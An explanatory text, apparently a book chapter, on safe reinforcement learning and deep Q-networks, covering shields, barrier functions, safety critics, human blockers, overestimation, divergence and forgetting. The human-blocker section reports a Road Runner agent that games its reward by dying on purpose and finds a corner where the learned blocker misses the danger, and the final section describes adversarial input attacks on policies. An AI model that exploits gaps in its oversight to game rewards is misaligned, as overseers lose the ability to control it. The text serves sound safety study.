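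*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the formal model directly from the program that runs a small grid world, then computes the shield once before training. The user does not have to write or inspect the model. This works because a grid world is a program with known rules. For a road or a hospital ward, somebody still has to write the model and check that it covers what can happen.

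### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Many physical systems have continuous positions and speeds, with no finite list of states to search. Control engineers describe their safe sets with functions instead. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state x, and the safe set consists of the states where h(x) is zero or less. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give the condition that keeps the system inside:

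dh/dt ≤ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes over time. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Deep inside the safe set, h is well below zero, so the condition lets h rise quickly. Near the boundary, h can rise only slowly, and at the boundary it can't rise at all, so the system can't cross.

For a slow robot that can change its speed at once, let h be minus its distance from a wall, and let α(h) be 0.5h. The condition then limits the robot's speed towards the wall to half the remaining distance per second: 5 metres per second at 10 metres, 0.5 at 1 metre and zero at the wall. If the agent proposes a faster action, a filter can replace it with the nearest permitted one, so the agent can explore freely within this limit.

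A Lyapunov function is similar but describes stability. It is zero at a desired state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. A system that starts below a certain level of the function therefore stays below it.

Both kinds of function require knowledge of how actions change the state, and an error in that knowledge can remove the protection. A car needs a more careful barrier than the robot because it cannot stop at once. Suppose the designer assumes that the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car then needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If wet tyres reduce the braking to 6 metres per second every second, a car that starts braking at that speed 25 metres from the wall hits it at 10 metres per second. Kushwaha and Biron note that an approximate model can reduce the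 need for complete prior knowledge, but the guarantee then has to allow for the approximation error.

### Learned safety critics

When nobody can write down the dynamics, the agent can learn to recognise danger from examples. A safety critic is a cost value that estimates the probability of a future violation. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one with the target

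c + (1 − c) γ_risk × (average of Q_risk(s′, a′))

where c is 1 if the current state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The average is over the actions that the agent's current policy might take next, as in Expected SARSA. If the estimated risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the agent back to safety. The task policy can then concentrate on reward.

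The discount factor γ_risk and the threshold determine how early the recovery policy takes over. With γ_risk = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in 11 steps has an estimated risk of 0.31, and one that is certain to happen in 12 steps has an estimated risk of 0.28. A threshold of 0.3 therefore triggers recovery 11 steps before the crash, which is too late if the agent needs 15 steps to avoid it.

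Thananjeyan and colleagues compared this method with five earlier safety methods in six simulated tasks, measuring the ratio of successes to violations. Its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles, it did three times better, although they ran each method only three times. Violations still occurred. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when they did, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation.

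The critic also has to be trained on failures before it can predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced the failures on purpose, for example by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps. The method still worked well with 1,000 but got significantly worse with fewer, and much worse without any training before the agent started to act. Researchers can stage collisions with plastic obstacles, but not with pedestrians. A critic trained on too few failures, or on the wrong kinds, can also assign a low risk to a dangerous action because its data contains nothing similar.

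### A safety filter trained with Q-learning

Q-learning can produce a safety filter directly. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) divide states into safe, unsafe and irrecoverable, where an irrecoverable state is one from which no action can prevent harm. They aim to design a reward that gives safe states positive values and irrecoverable states negative ones, so that a filter can block every action with a value of zero or less.

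To offset discounting, they make the penalty for entering the unsafe region grow with the time t since the episode began:

−1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ))

Every safe step earns the agent up to 1, depending on its distance from danger. With γ = 0.99, staying safe forever is therefore worth at most 100 in discounted reward. The penalty is 100 at the start and grows to about 746 after 200 steps, so its value discounted back to the start is always 100.

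Sue and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the system safe if the Q-values are exactly optimal. Because learned Q-values are only approximate, the researchers raised the threshold above zero, which blocks more actions. The table gives their results, averaged over ten training runs, for a simulated car whose shortest path to the goal crossed a forbidden area.

| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
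|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk term that fades during training | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.1 | 100% |

Among the three methods without violations, the filter had the highest return, but that was 85% lower than the unrestricted car's. Much of that loss may be unavoidable, since the unrestricted car could drive through the forbidden area. The same filter kept a completely random policy safe in every test episode. Violations occurred in about 1.2% of episodes when the filter was used with one of the trained policies it had not been trained with.

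### A human who blocks actions

Saunders and colleagues had a human watch every frame while an agent learned to play an Atari game at reduced speed. Whenever the agent proposed an action that the human considered catastrophic, the human replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on the human's decisions took over blocking for the rest of training.

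The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can still avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own barriers. The blocked agents learned both games without a single catastrophe, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each. The Space Invaders agent used a form of deep Q-learning, and the other agents used a policy-based method.

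In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, blocking cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them. The agent could earn more reward by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker failed to recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the blocker's training labels, which reduced deaths twentyfold. By trying many actions and repeating those that earned more reward, the agent in effect searched for the blocker's mistakes, though it had no intention of deceiving it.

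Human time is the other obstacle. The number of hours needed is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one example every 166 observations. The total was low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. The blocker would take longer to train with a safer agent. An agent that already avoids catastrophes might provide only one example in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 would then take about 110 days.

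Later methods make better use of each intervention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), one method gives an off-policy learner a negative reward when a human takes over the robot, so the human's correction need not be close to optimal. But most such systems still require the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps the human as a backup. This saves labour, but the second agent also has to learn to recognise danger.

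### When the agent relies on being blocked

Blocking changes what an agent learns about its own actions. Suppose a shield at junction B replaces every left turn with a right turn, which earns a reward of 10. The designer has to decide which table entry to update after each replacement.

If the agent credits the reward to the left turn that it proposed, both entries settle at 10 and the agent chooses between them at random. This is harmless while the shield is on, but without the shield the agent crashes on half its trips. If the agent instead updates only the right turn, which it made, the left turn's entry never changes from its starting value, and an agent with optimistic starting values will keep proposing it. Adding a penalty for each blocked proposal lowers the left turn's entry, so the agent learns to avoid that turn.

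Penalties have drawbacks too. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the penalised agents settled on a suboptimal path. The only agent to find the best path received no penalties and could rank three actions for the shield. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training whether or not the agent receives penalties. Thananjeyan and colleagues use no penalty and credit the outcome to the action the agent proposed. When they credited it to the executed action instead in an ablation test, the agent rarely completed its task because it could not connect its proposals with their results.

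Sorstkins and colleagues' experiments show an agent relying on a rollback rule, which returns it to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In the cliff task, the rule cut recorded falls from 2.2 to 0.004 per episode, while added penalties without the rollback changed the number of falls by less than 8%, up or down. In the taxi task, the plain agent took about 110 illegal actions per episode. With the rollback rule, illegal actions almost vanished, but there were about 111 rollbacks per episode, so the agent was apparently still attempting as many illegal actions as before. The rule also acts only after the agent has received the reward and reached the next state, so it works only where a fall can be undone.

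An agent may still need the blocker after it has learned from penalties. For some agents, Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking catastrophic actions but kept penalising them. In Pong, the agent never entirely stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty exceeded the most it could earn in a game. As catastrophes became rare, the network trained on fewer examples of them and partly lost what it had learned about how bad they were. The probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied over time between one in a billion and 30%.

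### Training in a simulator

Training in a trustworthy simulator avoids most of these difficulties, but Yang (2023) points out in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many real problems have no simulator of sufficient fidelity. Saunders and colleagues write that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical.

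Sue and colleagues' work with a soft robotic limb illustrates the drawbacks of an inaccurate simulator. Heated metal coils bend the limb, which has no simple equations of motion. The best simulator they could build from recorded movements had a typical error of about 15 degrees, while the filter had to keep the limb within 30 degrees of vertical. The filter succeeded on the real limb only after they raised its threshold from 0 to 90, which made it very conservative. They tested it on one fixed sequence of movements, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter would handle others.

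### Safe-Support Q-Learning

Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, so a designer can let a cautious behaviour policy do all the exploring. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) builds on this idea and assumes a behaviour policy that never leaves the safe set. This policy need not be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn which are better. A designer can write the policy by hand, add randomness to an existing controller, or train a network to imitate recorded safe behaviour.

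Under this arrangement, the agent never takes an unsafe action, so it never receives a penalty for one. In a table, the action keeps its starting value. With a neural network, its value is an untested estimate. Ordinary Q-learning may then choose the action because its estimated value is high.

Lim and colleagues respond by changing the target. In place of the best next action, they look for the best set of probabilities over next actions, and subtract a charge for departing from the behaviour policy. The charge is a number τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Solving this gives

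target = r + γ τ ln Σ b(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/τ)

where the sum is over all next actions and b is the behaviour policy's probability of each. Before using b in the formula, they mix in a little uniform randomness so that no probability is exactly zero. The agent never acts on this altered version during data collection. A very small τ brings back the ordinary maximum, while a very large one gives the average value under the behaviour policy.

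For example, suppose the next state offers a familiar action worth 5, to which b gives a probability of 0.99, and an untested action that the network wrongly values at 8, with a probability of 0.01. Ordinary Q-learning would value the state at 8. The learned policy takes each action with a probability proportional to b × exp(Q/τ), which leads to the following results:

| τ | Value of the next state | How often the learned policy takes the untested action |
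|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.54 | almost always |
| 1 | 5.17 | 17% |
| 10 | 5.03 | 1.3% |

The penalty discourages the untested action but does not forbid it. A larger τ protects more, but it also limits how much the agent can improve on the behaviour policy. The method's strict safety requirement therefore applies to data collection but not to the finished policy.

Lim and colleagues tested the tabular version on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no penalty for falling into a hole. Their handwritten behaviour policy never took an action that led into a hole. Ordinary Q-learning and the new method both learned from this policy's data, and both produced better policies. The new method learned faster, varied less across five random seeds, and assigned lower values near the holes.

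FrozenLake is a mild test, however, because all its rewards are zero or positive. An untried action keeps its entry of zero, which looks worse than any action known to lead to the goal. If every step gave a reward of -1 instead, an untried step into a hole would look better than the safe actions, and an agent using ordinary Q-learning would be much more likely to fall in.

Their other test was CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 500 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. Lim and colleagues counted any tilt beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. The behaviour policy was a network that imitated a standard feedback controller, with some randomness added. When the agent could only push left or right, the new method consistently reached the best possible performance, while most rival methods, including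 a plain DQN, failed or were unstable. Among policies that scored close to 500, those from the new method had the smallest maximum tilt in every setting and the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost every setting.

The new method became too cautious and performed poorly when the agent could apply any force and the behaviour policy came only from recorded data. Lim and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy. They also acknowledge that a policy learned from safe records may leave the safe set, so they do not use it to collect new data, and the agent learns from the records alone.

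Both tests started with a safe policy that was easy to obtain. On FrozenLake, the designer could see where the holes were, and for CartPole a classical controller already existed. The experiments thus support the new target for improving on a safe policy, but they do not test whether anyone could build such a policy for heavy traffic or for a patient whose condition is changing. The policy would have to avoid harm in every situation it encountered and still vary its actions enough for the agent to learn something new.

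## Replacing the table with a neural network

A Q-table for FrozenLake has 16 rows, one for each square. An agent that sees through a camera would need far more. The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the last four screens, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for 28,224 pixels in total. If each pixel can take 256 values, the number of possible states has about 68,000 digits, so an agent with a Q-table would hardly ever meet the same state twice, and almost every entry would keep its starting value.

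A neural network replaces the table with a formula that takes the screens as input and outputs one Q-value for each action. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, about 1.5 million in the 2015 version of DQN, and all states share them. When the agent learns from a crash in one street, its Q-values also change in similar streets, including some it has never seen. Without this generalisation, the agent could learn almost nothing from images. But learning about one state can also spoil the values of another, which cannot happen in a table.

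### The deep Q-network step by step

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept Q-learning's target and changed how the agent moves towards it. After every action, the agent stores the step (the state, action, reward and next state) in a replay memory. To learn, it draws 32 stored steps at random and calculates a loss for each:

loss = [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

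The expression in brackets is the same difference that the table update uses. Instead of changing one entry, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The program treats the target as fixed during this step, although the target also comes from a network.

The replay memory held the most recent million frames. The random draws matter because successive frames are nearly identical, and a network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever was on the screen. Mnih and colleagues describe a feedback loop: if the greedy action is to move left, most new data come from the left-hand side, and training on those data alone can make the network diverge. Mixing old and new steps weakens this loop. They chose Q-learning because the stored steps come from many earlier policies, so the agent has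 to learn off-policy.

The 2015 version also used an older copy of the network, called the target network, to compute Q(s′, a′) in the target. The training program replaced this copy with the current network every 10,000 steps (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*). Without the copy, an update that raised Q(s, a) would usually raise the values in the next state too, because the two states look alike, and the target would move away as the estimate approached it.

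The copy also slows the spread of penalties to earlier steps. Unless the network generalises between similar states, a penalty can move back only one step each time the program refreshes the copy. If a crash comes 50 steps after the mistake that caused it, the penalty will take about 500,000 training steps to reach the mistake.

### When a scratch costs as much as a death

Scores differ widely between Atari games, so Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. The 2015 version clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which leaves smaller rewards as they are. Both rules keep updates similar in size across games. Mnih and colleagues warned that this could affect performance, because the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

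Suppose a designer sets a penalty of −2 for scratching a parked car and −1,000 for killing a pedestrian. Clipping changes both to −1. In one situation, swerving is certain to scratch a parked car, while driving straight on has a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian. Under the designer's rewards, swerving is worth −2 and driving on is worth −500. Under the clipped rewards, swerving is worth −1 and driving on is worth −0.5, so the agent drives on.

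More training cannot correct this, because the network never receives the original rewards. The training curves still look normal. Later Atari experiments kept the clipping, so a designer who reuses their settings should check the rewards that reach the network.

Dividing every reward by 1,000 would preserve the proportions, but the penalty for the scratch would then be 0.002, too small to distinguish in a network whose outputs are off by 0.01. Another common choice, the Huber loss, leaves the rewards alone and limits the effect of large errors, so that an error of 2,000 moves the weights no more than an error of 1 does. This can hide rare accidents. For example, the delivery robot's shortcut has a true value of −1 when the penalty for a crash is 2,000. With a Huber loss that limits errors at 1, the estimate settles at about 0.999, almost the full value of a safe trip, because one crash in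 1,000 trips barely lowers it.

The squared loss gives the correct average, but large penalties then cause very large updates again. Counting harm in a separate cost value avoids this tradeoff, because a cost of 0 or 1 needs no clipping. Scratches and deaths would then each need their own cost, since a single 0-or-1 cost can't distinguish between them.

### Overestimation

The maximum in the target selects the highest estimate, which is often one with a large positive error. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. The target passes this excess back to the previous state, where taking the maximum adds more. If fresh errors of this size affected every state, the overestimates would build up to about 14 at γ = 0.9 and about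 150 at γ = 0.99.

Overestimates do harm only when they differ between actions, because an equal overestimate for every action would leave their order unchanged. The errors tend to be larger for actions that the agent has rarely tried, which in a dangerous setting are often the risky ones. Suppose the agent knows that one safe action is worth exactly 0, while nine risky actions are really worth −1 and their estimates have the same random errors as before. There is then a 79% chance that at least one risky action looks better than the safe one. *ADDQ* (2025) proves, for a simple class of problems, a lower bound on the overestimate that rises with the variance of the rewards and the number of actions. A large, rare penalty increases that variance.

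Overestimation is easy to detect where the agent can safely act. The designer runs the greedy policy, records the discounted rewards it collects, and compares them with the values the network predicted. When van Hasselt and colleagues did this in 2015, DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games they tested. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the scores fell just as the predictions began to climb. In Pong, the agent played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

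Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt had proposed for tables in 2010, uses two sets of values learned from different experience. One chooses the best next action and the other supplies its value:

target = r + γ Q₂(s′, the action with the highest Q₁ in s′)

In the example with ten equal actions, the first set still selects an action whose value it overestimates. The second set's errors are independent, so its estimate of that action averages 0, the correct value.

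Double DQN applies the idea without training a second network, by using the current network to choose the action and the target network to evaluate it. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. The score rose from 233% to 617% in Road Runner but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede.

The target network is only an older copy of the current one, so the two share many of their errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Its method trains two sets of Q-values that provide targets for each other and share most of the network's layers. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Two fully separate networks reduced overestimation further and often produced underestimates, but they played worse than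 the version with shared layers. Accurate values and good play are related, but one doesn't guarantee the other, so a designer has to measure both.

Double Q-learning can underestimate values because the first set of estimates may choose an action that isn't the best, and the update then uses the second set's lower value for that action. Clipped double Q-learning, common in actor-critic methods, uses the lower of two estimates. With independent errors of standard deviation 1, the lower estimate averages 0.56 below the true value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this downward bias as conservative, but preferable to an upward bias that can explode.

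A designer who applies the clipped method to a cost value should take the higher of the two estimates. A filter that picks the action with the lowest predicted harm from ten equally dangerous actions will already underestimate that action's harm by 1.54 standard deviations on average, and taking the lower estimate would hide even more of the danger.

The bias is still a concern, and is one reason Lim and colleagues replace the maximum in Safe-Support Q-Learning. Enwerem and colleagues note that networks can reduce it by learning a distribution of returns. The bias is especially harmful when the agent learns only from records, because the agent never tries the overrated action and so never discovers its true value.

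### Values that grow without limit

Noise causes overestimation, but Q-values can also grow without noise when three conditions occur together. The agent uses function approximation, so states share weights. It bootstraps, meaning its targets contain its own estimates. And it learns off-policy, so it updates states in different proportions than the policy it is learning about would visit them. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad.

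Leemon Baird published the standard example in 1995. In the textbook's version there are seven states and every reward is 0, so every true value is 0. The policy that the agent is evaluating always moves to state 7 and stays there. Eight weights produce the values:

value of state i = 2wᵢ + w₈, for states 1 to 6

value of state 7 = w₇ + 2w₈

Setting all the weights to 0 would give the right answer. But suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the others at 1, so that states 1 to 6 have a value of 3 and state 7 has a value of 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. If the agent updates all seven states equally often, six of every seven updates raise a value of 3 towards 11.88. Each of these also raises w₈, which counts double in state 7. With a step size of 0.01, the six updates raise state 7's value by about 1.07, while its own update lowers it by only 0.006. After one round,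 state 7 has a value of 13.06 and the others have 3.89. The target is now higher, and the values keep growing without limit.

Removing any one of the three conditions fixes the problem in this example. In a table, an update to state 1 would not change the value of state 7. If the agent learned from complete returns instead of estimates, every target would be 0. An agent that followed the policy would spend nearly all its time in state 7, where each update lowers the value slightly.

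Divergence can occur even when the data are not very unbalanced. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a smaller example with one weight w and two states, valued at w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. All rewards are again 0 and γ is 0.99. The note shows that w diverges when 99% of the updates are for the first state, but by the same formula, any share above about 4% is enough.

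DQN meets all three conditions, yet it learned to play many games. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tested how often the problem occurs. They trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. Since rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude, so they counted any estimate beyond that as "soft divergence".

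No run grew without bound. But 61% of the runs with ordinary Q-learning targets, which used no separate target network, produced impossible values at some point, compared with about 10% of those with double Q-learning. A version that corrected overestimation without using the target network's values was in between, at 33%. For ordinary Q-learning, the settings made a large difference:

| Setting | Lower rate of impossible values | Higher rate of impossible values |
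|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward in the target | 21% with ten steps | 94% with one step |
| Size of the network | 53% with small networks | 67% with larger ones |
| Choice of stored steps | 52% with random draws | 77% with strong priority for surprising steps |

Value estimates often rose past a million and then returned to a plausible size. Runs with impossible values mostly scored poorly, although some with values around 1,000 scored well because the values still ranked the actions correctly. In a game, a temporary spike loses the agent some points, but a robot that keeps learning while it works would choose its actions using those values until they recovered.

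A designer can use the same check. If one-step rewards lie between −100 and 10 and γ is 0.9, no true Q-value can be above 100 or below −1,000. Setting an alarm for network outputs outside that range takes almost no computation.

A target that sums several steps of real reward before adding an estimated value depends less on bootstrapping. A ten-step target also carries a crash penalty back ten steps in one update. However, the target then includes the effects of any random actions the agent took during those steps, so unless the designer corrects for this, the learned values partly reflect the agent's exploration, as SARSA's do.

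Van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) point out that a target network slows divergence in the two-state example but does not prevent it. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved convergence for several algorithms that add further restrictions on the weights, but only for linear formulas like Baird's. The theory has advanced little since then. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), Q-learning can be unstable even with a linear formula, although a variant with a target network and a cap on the values is provably stable.

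In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the training of deep Q-networks "notoriously unstable" and describe a further feedback loop. If the agent accelerates and receives a reward, the update raises the value of accelerating both in that state and in the next one, which looks similar. Accelerating is then more likely to have the highest value in the next state, which raises the target and pushes the value of accelerating up again. In the Atari game Alien, the best next action in the targets matched the action just taken far more often than expected with 18 available actions.

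If the agent keeps replaying one such step, the step's value climbs towards r/(1 − γ). For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, the highest possible value, so the alarm for impossible values would not detect it. The loop needs a positive reward, because a penalty lowers the value of the same action in the next state, and the maximum then comes from another action. The network can therefore exaggerate the benefit of speeding without equally exaggerating the harm of a crash.

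### Forgetting what a crash was like

A table entry changes only when the agent updates that state and action. If the agent stops turning left at junction B, the entry for that turn stays at −100. But a network's estimate for the left turn changes whenever training on other states changes the shared weights. Only repeated training on the crash keeps the estimate low, so the replay memory must contain a crash.

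As the agent improves, its replay memory contains fewer crashes. With one crash per 1,000 steps, a memory of a million steps contains about 1,000 crashes. With one crash per million steps, it contains one on average, and 37% of the time it contains none. With the 2015 settings, the agent drew 32 stored steps for every four it took, so it trained on each step about eight times before overwriting it. Once a crash has been overwritten, nothing stops the estimated value of the action that led to it from drifting upwards until the agent crashes again.

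*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a very simple game. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. A good policy only has to turn back before the top. DQN learned to do this quickly, but after further training it always moved right and fell off again. In Cart-Pole, where perfect play never drops the pole, DQN settled at a constant failure rate.

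During training, forgetting shows up as a crash count that falls close to zero and later rises again. The average score can hide this if crashes are rare, but it drops if they are common. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that a DQN agent averaging over 400 points in Breakout may average only about 200 after another long stretch of training. Designers usually respond by saving the network that tested best and training it no further. This prevents forgetting, but it only suits a policy that doesn't need to keep learning. Designers also have to consider crash rate, not only score, when choosing which version to save.

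*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same dependence on memory. Simulated cars were trained on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. One of the agents used soft actor-critic, which learns Q-values from a replay memory alongside a separate policy. This agent kept its earlier skills only as long as enough samples of the old tasks remained in its million-step memory. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, found forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tested, including reinforcement learning. They relate it to "policy churn", in which a few updates change the greedy action in a large share of all states.

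One remedy is prioritised replay, which draws steps with large prediction errors more often because they are the most informative. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports better scores than random draws on 41 of 49 games. The method is less suited to keeping crashes in memory. Once the network predicts a crash correctly, the error is small, so the crash is replayed less often, and the memory still eventually overwrites it. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) found that prioritising can also worsen interference between different parts of a game.

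A designer can instead keep crashes in a separate store that is never overwritten, and put one in every batch of 32. If the crashes happen by chance, this distorts the agent's estimate of their probability. An accident that follows an action once in 10,000 times would make up about 3% of the training examples for that action if the rest of each batch also came from it, so the agent would estimate its risk as about 300 times too high. Giving each stored crash a correspondingly smaller weight in the loss corrects the average. When Lipton and colleagues sampled crash states more often in their simple games, the agent did no better than plain DQN.

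Training more often on every stored step also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues found that with heavy reuse, a few weights can grow very large while most hardly change, which leaves the network less able to learn anything new.

### A learned fear of danger

Lipton and colleagues' own remedy, intrinsic fear, gives the agent a second network that estimates the probability F(s) that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last k states into a danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. It trains the second network on equal numbers from both stores and never deletes the dangerous ones, which is affordable because there are few of them. The Q-learning target then becomes

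target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. On the fatal step itself, the program subtracts the whole of λ.

On the hill, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole with k = 5, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear network detected danger only in the last five steps, too late to save the pole. With k = 20, it detected danger early enough for the agents to recover, and they did far better than plain DQN.

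Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear in three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe and using k = 5 and λ = 0.5. It raised the reward in all three games and also reduced lives lost in Asteroids. In Freeway, plain DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross the road. In Seaquest, the number of lives lost stayed about the same. They suggest that the agent may have found a strategy in which losing lives leads to higher reward.

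The results on the hill don't isolate the effect of remembering danger, because the two agents also received different penalties. The plain DQN lost only its future rewards when it fell, whereas the other agent also lost 40 on the fatal step. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large penalty alone would fail once the crashes had left the agent's memory, but they don't include a DQN with such a penalty in their comparison.

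A learned danger model also changes which policy is best. Unlike in potential-based shaping, the penalty is never offset later, so passing through a risky-looking state permanently lowers the agent's total reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that if ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the original best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, the new best policy loses at most λε in average reward per step. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, that limit is 0.005. With λ = 40, it is 0.4 at the same ε and reaches 1 at ε = 2.5%, where it guarantees nothing because 1 is the largest possible reward.

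This assumes that the danger model is correct. If it wrongly gives a necessary and safe state a 10% chance of catastrophe, then at λ = 40 the agent receives a penalty of 4 for every step it spends there, although the reward for a step is at most 1. The labels can also become outdated. An untrained agent may crash five steps after entering a narrow street that it could drive through safely once trained, but the street stays in the danger store. A second theorem shows that the loss from such errors shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but the examples of dangerous states come from catastrophes that have already happened.

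*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports an experiment with another type of agent, one that learns a policy directly. The agent still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. Restarting some episodes from situations that had ended badly made it steer more cautiously but did not raise its average reward, which suggests that here too, average reward can fail to reflect how cautious an agent is.

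### Confident values in unfamiliar states

A designer using a table can count visits to see which entries are still untested. A network gives a precise-looking number for any input, even a snow-covered road when it was trained only in summer. For such unfamiliar inputs, the number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from its training data.

A small experiment by van Hasselt, Guez and Silver shows that action values can be overestimated even when the data contain no errors. They fitted curves to the values of ten actions across a range of states. All ten actions had the same true values, and each curve was fitted to exact values at a limited number of states, with a different pair of neighbouring states left out for each action. A simple curve missed some of the known points, while a more flexible one passed through all of them but was further from the true values in between.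 Taking the highest of the ten estimates at each state then gave an overestimate almost everywhere.

So a low training loss is weak evidence about unfamiliar states, and the training curves won't reveal the problem. The designer has to test the agent in situations it did not reach through its own actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this in 2015 by starting Atari games from 100 points taken from a human expert's play. DQN's median score was 47.5%, about half the 93.5% it had reached from the usual starts. Double DQN dropped less, from 114.7% to 88.4%. These games could also last 30 minutes instead of five, so the new starting points may not explain the whole difference.

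The problem persists in recent work on learning from demonstrations. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) warns that a network trained on a few successful demonstrations may greatly overestimate the Q-values of states and actions far from those demonstrations, and so lead the agent toward them. To counter forgetting, the paper's method stores demonstrations and new experience in separate memories. This keeps the good examples available but adds no information about the states and actions that the demonstrators avoided.

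### Small changes that flip the greedy action

The greedy action depends only on which Q-value is highest, so a small error can change it when the top two values are close. Chen and colleagues call the difference between these two values the action gap. If the gap is 0.5 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the agent picks the worse of the two actions 36% of the time. Gaps are often small for an agent that acts many times a second, because it can correct most mistakes at the next step, but it may not be able to correct a mistake made near the edge of the safe set.

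A change to the input can have the same effect. Suppose raising any one of DQN's 28,224 inputs by 0.01 changes the gap between two actions' values by 0.00001, some upwards and some downwards. If someone shifts every input in whichever direction favours the worse action, the effects add up to 0.28, enough to reverse a gap of 0.2. A person looking at the screen might notice nothing. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the gap by only 0.0017, so a designer who tests the agent with random sensor noise can miss the weakness.

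*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) demonstrated such attacks on four Atari games. All three training methods tested were vulnerable, DQN seemingly more so than the two policy-based methods. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), Qu, Sun and colleagues changed only 0.01% of the input and made every policy they tested on Breakout much worse. They could completely mislead the DQN policy by altering just the most important 1% of frames.

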